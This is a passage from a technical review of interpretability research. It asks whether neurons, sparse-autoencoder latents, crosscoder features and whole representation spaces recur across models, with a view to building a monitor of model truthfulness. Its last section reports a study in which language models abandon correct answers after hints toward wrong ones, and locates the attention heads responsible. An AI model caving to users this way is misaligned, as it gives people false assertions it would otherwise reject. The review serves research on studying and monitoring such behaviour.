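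The universal neurons were mostly easy to interpret. The most common kind fires on a single word or piece of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters had their own neuron. Others respond to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical feature such as negation, or a topic such as places in Canada. Many universal neurons in later layers raise or lower the probability of a set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. None of the families that Gurnee and colleagues describe resembles a signal for whether a statement is true.

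*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on GPT2-small, found that 5.7% of neurons were universal three-quarters of the way through training, using a threshold of 0.5. The figure was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6. Over 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The paper also reports that ablating the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while ablating all the others changed them very little. This last result is difficult to believe. Taken literally, it means GPT-2 hardly needs about 94% of its feed-forward neurons, yet small models in the earlier experiments copied text badly after losing a single feed-forward block.

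Suppose a developer has a neuron-based target and sensibly describes the neuron by what it fires on rather than by its index. On these figures, a randomly chosen neuron has a 1% to 5% chance of having a close counterpart in a model trained from a new seed.

### From neurons to dictionaries

The low figures could arise even if the networks represent the same things. A model needs many more features than it has neurons. Since only a few features are present in any one piece of text, the model can store them as overlapping combinations of neurons, which researchers call superposition. One network might have a neuron that fires on cats and dates, and another a neuron that fires on cats and recipes. Both networks can represent cats well, because other neurons help distinguish cats from dates or recipes, but the correlation between these two neurons will be mediocre.

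Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo this packing. An autoencoder takes an activation vector $h$ and computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ is much longer than $h$, with between 16,384 and 131,072 entries in most of the studies below, but $\sigma$ sets nearly all of them to zero. The popular TopK version keeps only the $k$ largest, for example 64. Each entry is called a latent. Its row in $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines what it responds to, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat h$. Training adjusts both matrices to bring $\hat h$ close to $h$, so it favours any dictionary that rebuilds activations from a few directions, whether or not the model uses those directions.

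Latents come in no particular order, so researchers have to match them across dictionaries, just as they match neurons across models. Two dictionaries for the same model share its coordinates, so researchers can compare the latents' directions by cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions. Dictionaries for different models don't share coordinates, so researchers usually compare latents by when they fire, as Wang and colleagues did with Pythia and Mamba.

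Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired latents in this way across eight pairs of language models. They discarded pairs that fired mostly on punctuation or padding, pairs whose most activating tokens had no word in common, and latents that shared a partner with another latent. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained. They then compared how the remaining latents' directions were arranged in each model. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the similarity was 0.70, against 0.009 when they paired the same latents at random. Groups of latents with a common theme also had similar arrangements. In two Pythia models, 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83, against 0.15 after shuffling. In two Gemma models, however, the result for latents about countries was not clearly better than chance.

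This is reasonable evidence that latents with good partners are arranged alike in both models. It leaves open what happened to the other 80%. The Gemma comparisons also used only 22,500 tokens, so a latent that fires once in a thousand tokens would have fired about 22 times, which is little to base a correlation on. (Lan and colleagues report that changing the text or its length did not change the results drastically.)

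### Two dictionaries for one model

To interpret such a comparison, we need to know how many latents would have partners if the two models were identical. Wang and colleagues had already compared two sets of autoencoders on one Pythia model, and their results suggested that many latents would not.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the autoencoders' random starting weights. They then used a standard algorithm to match each latent in one autoencoder with a unique partner in the other, maximizing the average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least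 0.7 each time.

Two dictionaries trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, shared 30% of them. Two trained on Pythia-160m, each with about 33,000 latents, shared 42%. Even among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia-160m, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents looked meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary fired on single characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the first dictionary would have had no reason to doubt that the citation latent was one of the model's own features.

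Suppose a developer finds a truth latent in her current model, retrains the model, fits a new dictionary and finds no matching latent. If she started out thinking it equally likely that the new model had kept the feature or lost it, how far should this change her mind? At the rate for Llama 3 8B, a latent fails to reappear 70% of the time even when the model hasn't changed at all. If a lost feature never produces a match, the probability that the new model still has the feature falls only from 50% to

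$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 41\%$$

If false matches are rare, a match between dictionaries is strong evidence that a feature recurs, but a missing match is only weak evidence that it doesn't. The overlap between dictionaries trained on the same model also sets a ceiling on the overlap we can expect between different models. If a method matches 30% of latents within one model and 25% between two models, the two models may be nearly identical, or they may differ a good deal in the parts that neither dictionary captured reliably.

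### How much depends on the training recipe

Earlier work found that more than 90% of latents recurred between dictionaries for GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose point out that those dictionaries were smaller and used an older design, with a ReLU and a penalty on the total activation instead of a fixed number $k$ of active latents. In their experiments, the older design and longer training increased overlap, while larger dictionaries and a larger $k$ reduced it.

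In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of autoencoder on layer 7 of GPT-2. The older ReLU design was extremely stable across seeds but explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK version with about the same number of active latents.

Another option is to penalise large weights. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with three seeds on a version of Pythia-70m. Without the penalty, fewer than 2% of the latents were shared across seeds, by a test like Paulo and Belrose's. With the penalty, about 35% of the latents still in use were shared. But only about 1,700 of the 16,384 latents were still in use, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect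 most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary.

| Study | Model | Latents | What counts as the same latent | Share that recurs in another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Same partner and at least 0.7, by encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160m | 33,000 | As above | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Any latent with decoder similarity of at least 0.7 | About 75% on average |
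| Jedryszek and Crook, no penalty | Pythia-70m | 16,384 | As for Paulo and Belrose | Under 2% |
| Jedryszek and Crook, no penalty | Pythia-70m | 16,384 | Any latent with decoder similarity above 0.7 | Under 10% |

Gerasimov and colleagues' looser definition explains only part of the difference, since Jedryszek and Crook also tried a decoder-only test and still got under 10%. The rest must come from the models, the layers or the way each team trained its autoencoders. A developer therefore can't take a baseline from another paper. She has to fit at least two dictionaries to her old model, using the same method she will use on the new one.

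These results also make McCann's figures for Pythia-70m more puzzling. His dictionaries from different seeds had an average best similarity above 0.9, while Jedryszek and Crook's, trained on a single model without the penalty, reached 0.32 at most. One possible explanation is that McCann's autoencoders all started from the same random dictionary. Paulo and Belrose suggest that a shared start helps explain unusually good matches between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, whose autoencoders Google DeepMind had all initialised from a single seed.

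### What the unstable latents have in common

Paulo and Belrose measured how many latents recurred but could not tell whether the others mattered. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 layer and recorded, for each latent in one of them, the fraction of the other 95 that contained a similar direction. About 52% of latents, which they called stable, reappeared in at least 95% of the runs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% of the runs or fewer.

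The researchers tested how much each kind of latent matters by deleting random sets of latents from the reconstruction and putting the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2. They deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, which more than made up for the unstable ones firing less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%). Deleting unstable latents still had little effect on either the reconstruction or GPT-2's next-word predictions, while deleting stable ones did much more harm. The two kinds also differ in content. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents often mention word fragments or capital letters, whereas those of stable latents more often mention phrases, constructions and broader meanings.

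As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any of its latents were stable, yet automatic descriptions of them could still score well. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned, and recurrence across dictionaries is better evidence.

This is moderately good news for the truth target. If a model relies heavily on a signal of truth, the corresponding latent has a fair chance of being stable, though these experiments did not look for one. Developers can also improve how they build the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary. A target that refers to a latent from such a dictionary is less likely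 to depend on the chance outcome of a single run.

### Different axes for the same plane

Why would a latent fail to reappear if the model hasn't changed? Suppose that part of what a model represents varies within a plane, as the circle of weekdays does. An autoencoder's latents can only add, never subtract, so it takes three directions to cover the whole plane. One dictionary might use

$$a_1 = (1, 0), \quad a_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad a_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

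and another the three directions halfway between them:

$$b_1 = (0.5,\ 0.87), \quad b_2 = (-1, 0), \quad b_3 = (0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The activation $(3, 1.73)$ is $4a_1 + 2a_2$ in the first dictionary and $4b_1 + 2b_3$ in the second. Both are correct up to rounding, and both use two latents. Some activations need fewer latents in the first dictionary, and others need fewer in the second. For example, $(2, 0)$ is $2a_1$ in the first but $2b_1 + 2b_3$ in the second. If activations are spread evenly around the circle, neither dictionary has an advantage, and the random start determines which one the autoencoder learns.

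The highest similarity between any $a$ and any $b$ is 0.5, so at a threshold of 0.7 the two dictionaries have no latent in common, although they describe exactly the same plane. Suppose someone places Monday at $a_1$ and the other days in order around the circle, then names each latent after the nearest day. The $a$ latents would be Monday, Wednesday and Saturday, and the $b$ latents would be Tuesday, Sunday and something between Thursday and Friday. She might conclude that a model had lost its Monday feature when only the axes had changed.

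Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with known features. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders found the 80 again almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs.

In GPT-2, the directions of the unstable latents spread over about 60% of the available dimensions by the researchers' measure, compared with 80% for the stable ones. The main directions of variation among the unstable latents in one run described the unstable latents in other runs nearly as well as those runs' own main directions did. This fits the idea that different dictionaries divide up the same region differently, though the region in GPT-2 is much larger than the single plane of the simplest case. Gerasimov and colleagues say that they have shown how instability can arise, not that all of it arises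 this way.

Where the explanation does hold, a target should name the subspace rather than a single latent in it. For example, "the plane that holds the days of the week" refers to the same thing under both dictionaries, unlike "the Monday latent". *Convergent Learning* reached much the same conclusion about neurons in 2015.

### Training one dictionary on two models

A crosscoder reduces the problem of mismatched axes by using one dictionary for both models. In the version that *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes, both models read the same text, and each has its own encoder. The crosscoder averages the encoders' outputs and keeps the largest entries as a single list of latents. Each model's own decoder then rebuilds that model's activations from the list. The two models' activation vectors can have different lengths. Researchers also use crosscoders within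 one model, where, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a single latent can follow a pattern through several layers.

Latent $i$ adds the direction $d_i^A$ to model A's reconstruction and $d_i^B$ to model B's. To see whether both models use the latent, researchers compare the lengths of these vectors:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

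A value near 0.5 means the latent is shared, and a value near 0 or 1 means it belongs to one model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses the same measure to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. Lan and colleagues mention a related design, the universal sparse autoencoder, which is also meant to capture features that several models share.

Joint training may create shared features as well as find them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* warns that the training objective favours shared latents, because a latent that reduces the error for both models improves the objective more than a latent that helps only one.

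For the truth target, this could go wrong if model A represents whether a statement is true and model B represents whether most people would accept it. On a true statement that most people accept, each encoder gives 4, and the shared latent gets the average, 4. On a popular falsehood, A's encoder gives 0 and B's gives 4, so the latent gets 2, which is wrong for both models. If popular falsehoods make up one statement in a thousand, the error hardly affects training. Two separate latents would avoid the error, but both would have to be active on every ordinary true statement, taking up two of the limited number of active entries instead of one. The crosscoder would therefore tend to merge the two features into one latent, which would look like a shared feature.

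*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) offers only weak evidence that crosscoders overestimate what models share. It compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Its evidence is that the standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. But two separately trained models have unrelated coordinates, so even a feature that they do share should have a similarity near zero. The test would make more sense for a base model and its fine-tuned version.

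Better evidence for real sharing comes from vision models. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues trained joint dictionaries across the layers of two models and traced the circuits each model uses to recognise a class such as "rabbit". The latents that appeared in both models' circuits, typically a few hundred, were enough to reach 89–98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. Some of this success comes from the dictionaries' training objective, which included matching the models' outputs. A latent that merged two different concepts would also pass this test if the concepts coincided on the test images. Thasarathan and colleagues also transferred a class from one model to the other without further training the recipient, which is harder to explain away. For that to work, the shared latents must have had the right effects in a model that had not learned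 the class.

Thasarathan and colleagues also found hundreds of latents in each pair of models that both models represented but only one model's circuit used. Similarly, larger models still had induction heads but relied on them less. A joint dictionary could therefore contain a truth feature that two language models share, even if only one of them bases its assertions on that feature.

A shared latent does not prove a shared mechanism, but some checks would strengthen the evidence. Researchers could train a crosscoder on one trained and one untrained network, as Gerasimov and colleagues did with ordinary autoencoders, to learn how many "shared" features appear when the networks have no learned features in common. They could also ablate the latent in each model separately and compare the effects. For the truth target, the test set should include many popular falsehoods, because only those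 examples can reveal a merged latent.

### Reusing the old dictionary

After fine-tuning, a developer may not need a new dictionary, because the fine-tuned model inherits the base model's coordinates. The base model's autoencoder may still work, and every latent then keeps its old number. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested this on Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Autoencoders trained on the base model worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned version as autoencoders trained on that version, except at the deepest layer.

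Dictionaries can also still work after some of a model's weights are removed. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's published autoencoders to Gemma models after setting some of the models' weights to zero. In Gemma 3 1B, the autoencoder originally missed 1.1% of the variance in the activations. After half the weights were removed, it missed 2.4% or 7.7%, depending on the method used to choose them. With the more damaging method, the dictionary still accounted for most of the variance, but the average number of active latents fell from 11.4 to 4.5.

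Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that the same information can still be read from a few latents. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) followed Pythia-160m through repeated rounds of training on its own generated text. The original autoencoders got worse with each round, but a little extra training on the new activations largely restored their reconstructions. Information that a few latents had held still became harder to read from those few, especially from the single best latent, and retraining the autoencoder did not repair this loss.

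After such a change, a developer whose target depends on one truth latent could see an almost perfect reconstruction score and assume she can keep the old monitor. But she would first need to test the latent itself on statements she knows to be true or false, then alter it to see whether the model's assertions still change.

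## Whole representation spaces: the Platonic representation hypothesis and its recalibration

Researchers can compare two models' activations as a whole, rather than matching neurons or latents one by one, by testing whether both models treat the same inputs as similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim based on such comparisons. It proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data, such as images and text.

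The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and sentences are like the shadows, and the conjecture is that more capable models get closer to what casts them. Huh and colleagues suggest that models might therefore hallucinate less as they grow, if their training data are complete and varied enough. A developer with a truth target could hope for something similar, namely that every sufficiently capable model will have a recognisable signal of truth. (The natural abstraction hypothesis makes a related claim about individual concepts.)

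### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. First, a representation has to satisfy more constraints as data and tasks become more varied, so fewer candidates remain. Second, if there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to reach it. Third, training tends to favour simple solutions, and they expect this bias to be stronger in larger models. Kapl and colleagues' character-labelling experiment is a small example of the first cause, since different designs behaved more alike when only one solution worked.

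They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. In this world, every event produces exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share either. A model learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. The best such model gives observations $a$ and $b$ vectors whose product is, up to a constant,

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

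where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur together. If each has a probability of 0.01 and they occur together with a probability of 0.001, that is ten times as often as chance would predict, and the logarithm is 2.3. Two captions occur together exactly as often as the matching images do, so a text model and an image model end up with the same table of products.

In real data, one image can have many captions, and it is hard to see what image would match the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues credit their reviewers with the freedom-of-speech example, and acknowledge that two models cannot fully converge if their data contain different information. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) adds the conceptual objection that a statistical model of reality is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge to it. That seems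 right about the slogan, but it matters less for the mathematics, where the models do converge on a definite object, the table of products.

### Neighbour overlap and centred kernel alignment

To test the hypothesis, researchers need to measure how similar two models' activations are, and one common score is neighbour overlap. Both models process the same $n$ items, and for each item the researchers list the $k$ other items whose activations are closest to it in each model. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all items. If three of an item's five nearest neighbours are the same in both models, that item scores 0.6. Two unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is $10/1000 = 0.01$ for 1,001 items and ten neighbours.

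The other common score is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, researchers subtract the average activation from every item's activation. They then make a table $K$ in which the entry $K_{ij}$ is the product of the vectors for items $i$ and $j$. CKA compares the two tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K^A_{ij}K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (K^A_{ij})^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (K^B_{ij})^2}}$$

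This is the cosine similarity between the tables, with each table treated as one long list of numbers. It equals 1 if the tables are the same up to scale.

Neither score depends on a model's coordinates, because rotating the vectors leaves all their inner products and distances unchanged. Researchers can therefore compare models trained from different seeds or models whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

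The two scores can disagree sharply. Suppose two models each place six words on a line:

| | cat | dog | car | truck | rose | tulip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap for $k=1$ is perfect. But the middle group is vehicles in model A and animals in model B, and CKA is only 0.25. Neighbour overlap measures local agreement, while CKA mostly reflects the broad layout.

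### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that solved more of a standard set of visual tasks had representations more similar to each other than those of weaker models.

They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. They gave each image to the vision model and its caption to the language model, then measured how many of each pair's ten nearest neighbours the two models shared. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with vision models, even though they had not been trained on images.

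The highest score, however, was about 0.16. That is roughly 16 times chance, but it means the models agreed on fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference between the models.

### Why larger models can score higher by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways a larger model can seem more similar to other models when it isn't.

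One is width, the number of entries in the activation vector. CKA's numerator equals a sum of squared covariances between the directions of one model and those of the other. With a limited number of items, unrelated directions always covary a little by accident. Squares are never negative, so the accidents add up instead of cancelling, and wider models have more of them. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives the average score after researchers pair the items at random:

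$$\frac{\sqrt{D_A D_B}}{n-1}$$

Here $D$ is a model's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions over which its activations spread. With 1,001 items, two models score 0.1 by chance if each has an effective dimension of 100, and 0.3 if each has 300. The chance level of neighbour overlap is 0.01 in both cases.

The other is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 40-layer models have 1,600. The more pairs they compare, the higher the best score is likely to be by chance alone.

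To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each image has a random partner. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, recompute all the layer pairs and take the maximum again. After many shuffles, they have a distribution of the scores that these two models would get by chance. They set a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed and rescale the real score $s$:

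$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes $0.15/0.75 = 0.20$. A perfect score stays at 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same Wikipedia images. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ranking by ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive to short distances showed no similarity after calibration, so more capable language models agreed more with vision models on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

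Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. It is weaker because two models that agree on all distances must also agree on all neighbours, but the six-word example shows that models can agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances. They claim only a lack of evidence for global convergence, which is fair, since a correlation of 0.45 is still some way from zero.

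### Is global convergence really gone?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these differences, the paper uses a global measure that ignores exact distances. It builds each model's minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the items, and counts the links that two models' trees share. After calibration, this overlap still tended to rise with model size, as neighbour overlap did.

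They then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the models. If $r$ is the ratio of the longer length to the shorter, after rescaling each model's distances, the link's weight is $e^{-(\ln r)/t}$, where a smaller $t$ is stricter. At $t = 0.1$, similarity fell to between 35% and 39% of its original level, and at $t = 0.01$ to between 5% and 6%, with little difference between local and global links. The test at $t = 0.01$ is extremely strict, since even a 1% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.37, and a 10% difference reduces it almost to zero. The result at $t = 0.1$, where a 10% difference leaves a weight of 0.39, is more informative.

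The tree also captures less global structure than it seems to. In the six-word example, each tree has five links, and the two models share three: cat–dog, car–truck and rose–tulip. All three join nearest neighbours, and the models disagree on both links between groups. The tree always includes the link from an item to its nearest neighbour, so two models can score well through local agreement alone. *From Plato to Aristotle* reports that about 88% of the links shared by real vision and language models joined an item to its nearest neighbour. The models also shared more links between groups than chance would predict, but there was no clear sign that this increased with model size.

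The same paper also questions Gröger and colleagues' explanation of why CKA lost its trend. CKA's chance level differs from layer to layer, but calibrating the maximum subtracts a single threshold, close to the highest chance level of any layer pair. Suppose a small model's best layer pair scores 0.50 with a chance level of 0.10, while another pair has a chance level of 0.35. The threshold will be about 0.35, so the calibrated score is $0.15/0.65 = 0.23$. In a larger model, the best score rises to 0.55 and the highest chance level to 0.45, so the calibrated score falls to $0.10/0.55 = 0.18$. Calibration has reversed the trend, even if the best pair's chance level is still 0.10.

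This pattern appeared in some families of language models but not in others. The table shows the rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over the vision models:

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

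That conclusion is sound, but their explanation is incomplete. They expected LLaMA-1 to keep its trend if they calibrated each layer pair before taking the maximum, but it still reversed, to −0.88. They also had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA. The standard procedure caps extreme activation values before comparing models. Without that step, the trends at the middle layer of BLOOMZ changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. If such a small choice can reverse even the local trend, it would be unwise to predict the next model's internals from either trend.

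### Broad categories and fine distinctions

Neighbour overlap also depends on how many items researchers compare. Among 1,024 captioned photographs, the nearest neighbour of a red sports car may be another vehicle in both models, because the set contains nothing closer. Among millions, the nearest neighbour in a vision model might be a photograph of a car in the same pose, while in a language model, which compares only the captions, it might be a caption about the same make of car.

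When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of items from 1,024 to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they instead compared the nearest 1% of items at every dataset size, the overlap stayed stable. They conclude that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also found that recent language models no longer become more similar to vision models as they get better at reasoning and knowledge tests, although the original trend partly continues on tests closer to text prediction.

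*From Plato to Aristotle* attributes at least part of the drop to the change of scale, since the ten nearest of 15 million items are much closer together than the ten nearest of 1,024. But increasing the scale does not reduce the overlap between every pair of models. As the number of test images grew from 256 to 16,384, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the overlap between copies of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds hardly changed.

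For most alignment targets, comparing two language models matters more than comparing a language model with a vision model, and the evidence for agreement between language models is more encouraging. With millions of items, pairs of models that handle the same kind of data still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. Koepke and colleagues also took detailed captions of images from a single category and ranked all pairs of captions by similarity. The rankings from six language models, including models from different families, correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. So language models can agree closely even on fine distinctions, at least about the content of image captions.

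### Where the shared neighbourhoods come from

Models might share neighbourhoods because they all represent the same reality, or because their training data have a common structure. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked out the second possibility for artificial languages. Each sentence starts as abstract symbols, which rules expand step by step into words. Two languages share the rules applied first but have different later rules and different words. The best way to predict the next word is to infer the abstract symbols from the words so far, then apply the rules to those symbols. The shared part of this computation falls in the middle layers, where real multilingual models also represent a sentence and its translation most similarly. Even separate transformers, each trained on only one of the artificial languages, had similar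 middle layers.

Similar neighbourhoods did not guarantee that a probe for one language would work on the other. Within one bilingual network, the two languages shared coordinates only if the training data contained enough sentences that mixed them. Doshi and colleagues therefore distinguish similarity from the stronger property that a readout fitted in one setting works in another without refitting. Scores that are unaffected by rotation cannot detect this property. Separately trained models normally lack it, so a developer would have to refit or translate her probe even if neighbour overlap were perfect.

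Shared structure in the data can also be superficial. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested four language models. Concepts from the same topic clustered reliably in three of them, but synonyms with different wording did so only in Mistral. This fits grouping by co-occurrence in texts better than grouping by meaning, though the paper leaves the question open. The same problem could affect the truth target. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Rome is the capital of France" share a topic and nearly all their words, so two models could both place them close together without either model separating true from false.

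### What an activation is about

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object to the hypothesis on philosophical grounds. They argue that similarity between models does not determine what either model represents, and illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state usually occurs when an animal sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. We could say that the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents "dog, or horse in poor light" and is always right. The state correlates better with the second description, so correlation alone can't justify preferring the first.

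Philosophers have tried to solve this by looking at a state's function. On one view, what a state represents depends on how later parts of the system use it and on whether that use leads to success. Landau and Keren note that such functions can come from learning as well as from evolution, so the view can apply to language models. But CKA and neighbour overlap compare only patterns of activation, so they don't measure what the patterns are for.

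The objection mainly challenges the claim that models are recovering the structure of reality, not the measurements. But it also matters directly for the truth target. A signal that is active for both true statements and popular falsehoods could be a truth signal in a model that represents the falsehoods as true, or a signal for what people accept in a model that represents them as false. In the first case, a model that asserts a popular falsehood is honest but mistaken. In the second, the developer has written her target around the wrong signal. Finding an identical activation pattern in a second model would not help her decide between the two. It would help to know whether later layers use the signal to predict what will happen in the world or only what people will say.

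### High similarity without a shared truth signal

Simple calculations show how little a high similarity score can reveal about one concept. Suppose two models arrange statements by topic in exactly the same way, and topic accounts for ten times as much variance as one further direction. In model A, that direction tracks truth. In model B, it tracks something unrelated to truth or topic. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{10\times 10 + 1\times 0}{10^2 + 1^2} = \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.99$$

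The models would look almost identical, even though only one has a truth signal. A few directions may dominate real comparisons too. When Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models, three directions of variation accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA.

Two models can have high neighbour overlap and still draw a concept's boundary in different places. For example, two models might represent 1,000 statements, half of them true, and differ only in where they put ten popular falsehoods. Model A puts them with the other false statements, while model B puts them with the true ones. With ten neighbours per statement, the neighbour lists for those ten falsehoods differ almost completely between the models. In the other 990 lists, only about 2% of the entries differ, because a popular falsehood appears in one model's list but not the other's. The models disagree about the statements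 for which the developer most needs a truth signal, but their overall overlap score is still about 0.97. Researchers measured scores of only 0.35 to 0.62 between real models of the same kind.

Similarity scores also don't measure causal role. Suppose someone edits a model so that its later layers can no longer read the truth direction in layer 14. The layer 14 activations stay the same, and so does every similarity score computed from them, but the model's assertions no longer depend on that direction.

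As with crosscoders, the choice of test items matters. Topic can't dominate the score if the statements are all on one topic, are worded similarly, and include many popular falsehoods. If the statements in such a set had different neighbours in two models, a developer would have good reason to doubt that her target carries over from one model to the other, but she would still need a causal test if the neighbours matched.

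## Fine-tuning: hint-following heads and misalignment directions

Developers usually fine-tune a base model first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of answers where raters preferred one to the other, and sometimes finish with reinforcement learning that rewards answers that pass a program's check. A mechanism can stay in the same heads and layers through all these stages and still gain or lose influence over what the model says.

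### Giving up a correct answer

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, followed one such mechanism through these stages. After a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, they asked it again with a hint toward a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B". If the model switched to that option, it had caved. The other three kinds of hint were a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and a worked example that gave the same question with the wrong answer. Depending on the model and the hint, post-trained models caved on between 4% and 98% of the questions they had answered correctly without a hint.

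The truth target should catch this kind of failure, since the model asserts something it would otherwise have rejected. (Gupta and colleagues did not test a truth probe.)

They looked for the responsible attention heads at the last position of the prompt, where the answer begins. They call a head a reader if it most often attends to the letter of the hinted option. They call it a writer if it mostly attends elsewhere, but resetting its output to what it was without the hint often restores the correct answer. They ranked heads by how many switches were undone by resetting each one alone, then reset the highest-ranked heads together, mostly on switches they had not used for the ranking.

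| Model | Heads reset | Switches undone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8 | 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 | 69% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7 | 80% (suggested answers only) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 8 | 44% |

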